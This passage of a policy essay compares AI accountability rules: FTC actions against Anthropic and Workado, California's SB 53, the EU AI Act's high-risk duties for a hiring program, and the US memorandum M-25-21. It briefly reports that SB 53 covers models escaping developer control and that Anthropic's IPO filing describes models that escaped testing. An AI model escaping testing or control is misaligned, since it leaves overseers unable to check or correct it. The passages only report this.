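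On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching the listing to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, suggests that this confirms the company's warning. The evidence for that is thin, because the FTC had sent OpenAI the same kind of subpoena, and its spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they do not establish that anyone broke the law.

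### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes of such harm, including a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

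Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not misstate whether they follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them per violation.

SB 53 is broader than the FTC's law in that the statement doesn't have to be aimed at consumers, so a false assurance to a legislator could count. But SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, whereas good faith is no defence to a charge of deceptive advertising. The exemption makes sense because experts disagree on the subject, though it will make some cases hard to prove.

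In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. A company that writes its own framework can reduce the risk of such accusations by making vaguer commitments.

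Before SB 53 passed, Anthropic endorsed it, and OpenAI urged California to treat companies that met federal or European standards as compliant with the state's rules.

### Altered outputs as deception

The Trump administration wants to use the federal ban on deception to override some state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the FTC to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC proposed a policy statement on this in 2026.

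The argument is that people expect an AI model to give its most accurate answer, so if a state makes a company change that answer and the company does not tell them, it misleads them. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, so it would override the state's requirement. The president's order cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example and suggested that the law might force models to produce false results.

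The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is among the objectors. The proposal faces a legal difficulty because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind the courts. They would have to decide whether a particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act. There may often be no conflict. For example, a lender can obey Colorado law without deceiving applicants if it tells them that it has adjusted its scores to comply.

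It is also unclear which outputs count as truthful. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle has made a factual error, but a score for a job applicant is a prediction, and nobody yet knows whether it is correct. If the model learned from biased hiring records, a score adjusted for that bias may be more accurate. Developers also routinely alter outputs without any state's involvement, as OpenAI did with its unannounced GPT-4o update. If an unannounced alteration is deceptive when a state requires it, one that a company makes on its own would seem to be deceptive too.

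### What enforcement after the fact can do

Workado advertised its accuracy figures until about June 2024, and the FTC made its order final 14 months later. The company then had until February 2026 to email existing subscribers. Someone who subscribed in September 2023 might have waited 29 months to learn that the FTC considered the 98% accuracy claim unfounded. Nobody got a refund under the order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it much harder for the FTC to recover customers' money, although a company that violates a final order risks penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

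The notices also do not reach many of the people the detector may have harmed, because only subscribers receive the email. The complaint mentions students wrongly accused of cheating and journalists whose articles editors rejected. These students and journalists may never have used the detector.

The case is more useful as a warning to other companies. A developer can read the complaint and check whether its own test data resembles what its customers submit, which costs far less than a dispute with the FTC. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which issued guidance on AI in August 2026, enforces a code with a similar rule that advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. It cannot fine advertisers, and mainly gets advertisements changed or withdrawn and publishes its rulings.

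Companies may also respond by claiming less. Workado can comply with the FTC's order by never mentioning accuracy again. In the email the FTC drafted for it, the company hopes that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Nobody can prove that sentence false, but it doesn't help a teacher decide whether to trust the detector when it highlights text in red. A competitor that honestly advertised 74.5% accuracy would take on more legal risk than one that called its detector "industry-leading", because the law generally treats vague praise as opinion.

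An agency could reduce this problem by making clear that it will accept a modest, well-described result. For example, a company might state that its detector caught 53% of AI-written marketing texts and wrongly flagged 4% of human ones in a test on a given date. A company with poor results would still have little reason to publish them. Only a duty to disclose would change that. SB 53 requires companies it covers to publish a framework, and EU law requires accuracy figures for some systems.

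Securities law already requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing covers its potential liability for the actions of AI agents and describes models that escaped testing. The FTC Act imposes no general duty to give the same information to someone buying a subscription.

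## General rules: the EU AI Act and the US memorandum for federal agencies

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will require AI companies to tell customers how well their products work if it classes them as high-risk, which American consumer law does not generally do. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems will also have to keep logs, arrange human oversight, monitor performance and report serious incidents. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The closest American equivalent is a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which covers only the federal government's use of AI. Its deadline passed in April 2026.

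### A hiring program under the AI Act

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Suppose a provider sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket uses it to decide whom to interview. Once the rules apply, the two companies will have these duties:

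| Subject | Provider | Supermarket (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build the program so that it records events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare it in the instructions | Follow the instructions and supply suitable input data |
| Oversight | Design the program so that a person can override or stop it | Assign competent, trained staff with the authority to do so |
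| Notice | Give the supermarket the instructions | Tell applicants, and any staff the program affects, that it is in use |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the program is in use | Watch the program in use and inform the provider where relevant |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Tell the provider at once, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |

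The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the deployer's duties in *Article 26* and the accuracy rule in *Article 15*. Article 15 sets no minimum figure, and the provider chooses what to measure. If the provider measures how often the program agrees with recruiters' past choices, a program that repeats their prejudices will score well. The same article requires robustness, meaning resilience to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness rules.

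Under Article 14, the person overseeing the program must be able to disregard a ranking, or stop the program in a safe state with a button or similar control. For the supermarket, a safe state probably means that recruiters read the applications themselves. At three minutes each, 3,000 applications would take 150 hours, or about four weeks for one recruiter. If nobody has that time, staff will be reluctant to stop the program.

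### What the supermarket can find out

The supermarket can see how well the people it hires perform, but not how well the people it rejected would have performed. It can partly make up for this by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the ranking.

Suppose the provider declares that the program shortlists 85% of suitable applicants. It shortlists 200 of 1,000, and recruiters judge 120 of those suitable. The recruiters also read 200 of the 800 rejected applications and find ten suitable people, which suggests about 40 among all 800. The program has therefore found 120 of roughly 160 suitable applicants, or about 75%. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure probably lies between 63% and 84%, so the supermarket has good reason to contact the provider.

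The Act may not require this check, because the supermarket has to monitor the program "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If the provider leaves sampling out of the instructions, customers are less likely to discover a fault.

The six-month minimum for logs is also short for this purpose. An employer that reviews its hiring every January could have deleted the logs from before July. However, the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so an employer that hires once a year arguably has to keep its logs longer.

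Since July 2026, the Act has allowed deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check for bias. This permission comes with strict safeguards and does not require them to check. The provider will have to examine its own training and test data for bias, but the people in that data may differ from the supermarket's applicants.

The provider has a broader legal duty of continuous validation. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a system for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the program's lifetime so that the provider can evaluate whether it still complies. A provider with 50 customers can also combine their results to detect a fault that no single employer has enough applicants to see.

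If the program runs on another company's language model, the provider and that company must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement could require advance notice of model changes, which customers of chat models have often not received.

### Reporting a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a faulty ranking can count as one even though it rarely injures anyone. Suppose that on March 1, 2028, the supermarket discovers that the program has been marking down applicants who took maternity leave. The supermarket must immediately tell the provider and the authorities. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think that using the program as instructed puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

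Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report once it establishes that the program probably caused the breach, and by March 16 at the latest. It may send an incomplete report first. The provider has ten days to report a death, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The two-day limit might apply if the program has harmed applicants in several EU countries.

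The report normally goes to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. It goes instead to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if the same company made both the program and the general-purpose model it uses. The AI Office also handles systems built into very large online platforms, such as LinkedIn.

The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or withdrawal, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before changing the program in a way that could obscure the cause.

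These deadlines start only once somebody becomes aware of the incident. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so somebody has to compare groups of applicants to find a pattern. If neither company makes that comparison, the 15-day period may never begin.

EU device law already requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act limits its own reporting requirement for these devices to breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis model contributed to a death in a European hospital, the manufacturer would report it under device law.

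### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main duties for high-risk AI. It moved them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the law is expected to take full effect in 2028.

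The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on providers' monitoring and incident reports, which are in a different chapter and have formally applied since August 2, 2026. They probably bind almost nobody yet, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that define such systems do not apply until the later dates.

Many existing systems will be exempt even after those dates. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of its ranking program before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers employers that use the program. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

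An unchanged program can still become less accurate as jobs and applicants change, so the exemption lifts monitoring duties for systems that may need monitoring. It also discourages improvement, since a redesign that reduces bias could bring the program under the full rules. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

### Standards and the monitoring template

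The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn words like "appropriate" into methods that an engineer can follow. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, or how a provider organises its procedures and responsibilities. It took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is not specific to any sector, and it doesn't specify how accurate a hiring program should be or how to measure its accuracy. It is part of a suite of standards that CEN-CENELEC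 is developing.

The template for monitoring plans is not ready either. The Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due on September 2, 2027, three months before the hiring rules begin. The European Union argued that this would let providers tailor monitoring to their organisations. But authorities will find it harder to compare plans that share no format.

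### The American memorandum

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), better known as M-25-21, took effect on April 3, 2025. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards. It does not cover national security systems.

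The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to public services. AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

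A federal agency that wanted to use the supermarket's ranking program would first have to test it and write an impact assessment. If the provider refused to share its code, the agency could query the program and study the outputs, for example by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except that one shows a gap for maternity leave. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the program would then review the assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the risk.

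After launch, the agency must monitor for changes in the system, its data and how staff use it. Vought also requires training for operators, human oversight, a chance to appeal where appropriate, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The system must have a suitable fail-safe, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices".

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices. After that, they had to safely stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Unlike the AI Act, the memorandum covers existing systems as well as new ones.

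There are two main exceptions. Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days of granting it and, where the law allows, publish a summary of the reasons.

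### What agencies had done by the deadline

The deadline was April 3, 2026. Soon afterwards, reporters contacted 28 agencies and examined the inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed result:

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields for each; retired four other uses or returned them to pre-deployment |
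| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported having the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Had met some requirements; gave no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met all the requirements |
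| Energy | 2 deployed, both since reclassified | No longer counted either as high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | Had posted no updated inventory |

These are the agencies' own accounts, and nobody audited the systems. A completed field in an inventory does not show that the test was any good. NASA's entry is useful because it is less favourable than the agency's statement to reporters.

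The missing inventories matter more than the gaps at NASA. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department's operations had been limited during a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a deadline agencies had known about.

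Reclassification is harder to judge. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. General office assistants seldom provide the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, so the change may well have been correct. But an agency can also escape the rules by reclassifying its uses. According to FedScoop, earlier compliance plans showed that some agencies decided what was high-impact more carefully than others.

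Agencies had rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although the department had not classed the tool as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expected waivers to become more common.

### Thresholds, monitoring data and withdrawal

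Whether either set of rules works depends largely on three decisions:

| Question | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the performance threshold? | The provider, guided by standards once they exist | The agency |
| Who sees the monitoring data? | Mainly the provider; the authorities can demand documentation | The agency; OMB can ask for proof that it follows the required practices |
| What triggers withdrawal? | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a failure to comply | A missing practice, or risks the agency cannot properly reduce |

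Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 sets a numerical minimum for how well a hiring program must perform. M-25-21 does provide a baseline, because the impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process. If human screeners found 80% of qualified applicants in a blind test, the agency could require the program to match them. The AI Act doesn't require this comparison, so a provider could declare that its program finds 60% of qualified applicants and comply unless someone showed that 60% was inappropriate.

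Neither system gives the public much monitoring data. American inventories and waiver summaries do show which uses an agency considers high-impact and which safeguards it has waived. The EU, by contrast, has reduced disclosure on one point. Under the Act, a provider may declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as a program that ranks applicants would. The provider must still register the system and keep its reasoning on file, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to include a short summary of the reasons in the EU database.

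The US rule for when to withdraw an AI system is easier to apply than the EU's. Anyone with access to an agency's records can check whether it has completed an impact assessment, whereas proving that hiring software threatens fundamental rights may take months of statistical analysis. But an agency can satisfy much of the memorandum with paperwork. The memorandum requires a plan to stop using AI that performs below an "appropriate" level, but lets the agency decide what that level is.

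Enforcement will probably be stronger in the EU than in the US because it does not depend on the organisation using the system. An authority can order a system's withdrawal and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority. The US memorandum, M-25-21, creates no rights for the public, so an applicant for a federal job could not sue an agency for breaching it.

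### Cost, self-assessment and delay

Industry argued for the delay on the grounds that companies could not prepare for requirements nobody had defined, and the European Union largely agreed. According to the Omnibus, late standards and late national authorities made the burden heavier than expected, and keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly. A provider that built its own accuracy tests in 2026 might have had to replace them when the standard appeared. The experts at NIST's workshops similarly reported a lack of trusted monitoring guidelines.

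Compliance costs are moderate for a product with many customers. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. For a hiring program with 200 customers, that would be about €120 to €200 per customer. With three customers, it would be roughly €8,000 to €13,500 each, which could put a small provider out of the market. The Omnibus therefore lets smaller companies use simpler documentation, though it does not make testing cheaper.

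Critics object that providers of hiring software will assess their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. The sepsis model in American hospitals is good evidence for this concern. It performed better in its vendor's tests than in independent ones, partly because of how the vendor defined sepsis. A hiring provider could make the same kind of mistake in good faith and then certify its own result. M-25-21 requires somewhat more, though its independent reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

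The delay also postpones duties that do not need a technical standard. An employer can keep logs, tell applicants about the program and read a sample of rejected applications without an agreed measure of accuracy. The EU could have started these duties in 2026 and postponed only the requirements that depended on missing standards. Uuk reports that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

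The standards are now disputed too, because they will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The new dates in the Omnibus are fixed, so the hiring rules will begin in December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is late again.
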